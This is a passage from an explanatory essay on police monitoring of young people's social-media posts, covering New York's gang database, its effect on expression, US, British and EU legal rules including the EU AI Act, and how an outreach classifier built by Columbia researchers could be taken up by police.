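The harm falls mostly on people who never shoot anyone. The police can respond to the 99 percent figure by noting that most of New York's shooting victims are also Black or Hispanic. This explains where detectives look, but it doesn't show that they list the right people. A white teenager's post can't be counted as an admission if no detective follows that teenager. *Under the Gun Part 2* (Chaffers, 2026) groups the database with stop-and-frisk, the mass street searches of mostly Black and Latino New Yorkers that a federal judge found unconstitutional in 2013. The inspectors heard, mainly from advocacy groups, that fear of being listed strains relations with the police.

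Fear of monitoring can also change what people say. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that people who think the government is scoring their posts may stop expressing critical views. Teenagers in feuding neighbourhoods would probably hold back more personal messages, such as those mourning the dead. Many such messages on Chicago's South Side use a gang's name for the neighbourhood. In New York, where the police look for the language and symbols of gang membership, they could take a message like that as an admission of membership. A grieving boy would be safest posting nothing, and then a worker who might have comforted him wouldn't know he was grieving.

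A detective can also mistake a mourner's anger for aggression, as the Chicago classifiers sometimes did. A visit from an officer may then confirm the mourner's belief that the police see him as a suspect.

Police use of social media does most of its good in investigations that begin with a crime or a specific threat, and most of its harm when police watch people in advance and keep lists of them. Police can look through a suspect's posts after a shooting without keeping a standing file on his classmates. The hardest cases come when a gang member has just died and his friends are posting angrily but nobody has threatened anyone. Police then reasonably fear retaliation but have very little evidence about any one person, and sending more patrols to the area seems easier to defend than adding names to a list.

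### Rules in the United States, Britain and the European Union

No general federal law in the United States limits how police read public posts. Police usually need a warrant to obtain private messages from a platform, but not to look at posts that a user's friend shows them. In a 2012 gang case, *United States v. Meregildo*, a federal judge in New York ruled that a man had lost his privacy claim over posts visible only to his Facebook friends, because one of those friends was free to share them with the police.

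Cities can add their own rules, such as New York's POST Act of 2020, which makes the police publish a policy for each surveillance technology but forbids little. Judge Cogan's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) describes how the department's 2021 policy disclosed the criteria for the gang database. Gotham Gazette's *Why We Should Abolish the NYPD's Gang Database, Not Reform It* backed a City Council bill to close the database, on the ground that better procedures don't settle whether it should exist. The police have kept the database but tightened its procedures. Their 2026 policy no longer lets the officer who nominates someone serve as one of the two sources, and it promises quarterly checks that parents have been told. The policy still allows a person to be added on the basis of their own posts alone.

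Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to bar any police agency that receives federal money from using AI to analyse the sentiment of whole populations' posts. Detectives could still follow a suspect's public online activity, but police might not be allowed to scan a whole neighbourhood's posts for aggression, depending on how the law defined a population.

In Britain, officers can generally look at a public profile without authorisation. Official guidance under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 says that systematically monitoring one person may need formal approval, and that an officer who forms a relationship under a false identity may need approval as an undercover source. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to send a message that threatens death or serious harm. Prosecutors must prove that the sender intended someone to fear that the threat would be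 carried out, or was reckless about it. A model's score would be as little help in proving this as it would be in an American court.

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Software that flags a post for an officer to read would therefore probably remain legal, but a system that used only teenagers' online profiles to rank them by how likely they were to shoot someone would not.

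The EU's AI Act treats police systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime as high-risk rather than banned, so they require testing, documentation and human oversight. Researchers trying to predict who will be shot, the better-supported aim, would face an easier legal path in Europe than those trying to predict shooters. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

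### How an outreach tool reaches the police

The Columbia researchers foresaw that police might want their software. Chang and colleagues list wrongly identified tweets, greater police involvement and loss of privacy among its risks. They disguised the tweets, restricted access to the data and left violence-prevention organisations to decide "if and when to involve law enforcement". These groups know the young people and depend on their trust.

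Those safeguards restrict use of the data more than use of the method. The team published its code and described its method, so a police department could apply both to posts it gathers itself, without signing the researchers' agreement. Fowler has proposed alerts for officers, which shows how easily the method's purpose can change.

Funders and software companies can also have other interests. DARPA, the US military's research agency, partly funded Chang's project. Nothing in the paper suggests that DARPA wanted to use the tool against gangs, but residents asked to trust it might reasonably want to know who funded it. A company that sells software to an outreach group can also sell it to the police, whatever the group has promised its clients.

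An outreach group that never shares its alerts may still have to hand them over if a prosecutor learns that it flagged a suspect's post the day before a shooting and asks a court to order the release of its records. Certificates of Confidentiality, which the US government issues for research, can protect data that identify participants, but an alert service that is no longer a study probably wouldn't qualify. The group's best protection is to delete alerts quickly, so that it has none to hand over. Deletion would have to be routine, because destroying records after a court has asked for them is a crime.

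New York's policy also lets the police share material from the gang database with community leaders and civic organisations to further an investigation or address a local concern. A worker who accepted a list of names might reach some young people sooner. But he would also be treating a birthday greeting or an emoji as a reason to visit someone, and he could hardly tell them that he had nothing to do with the police.
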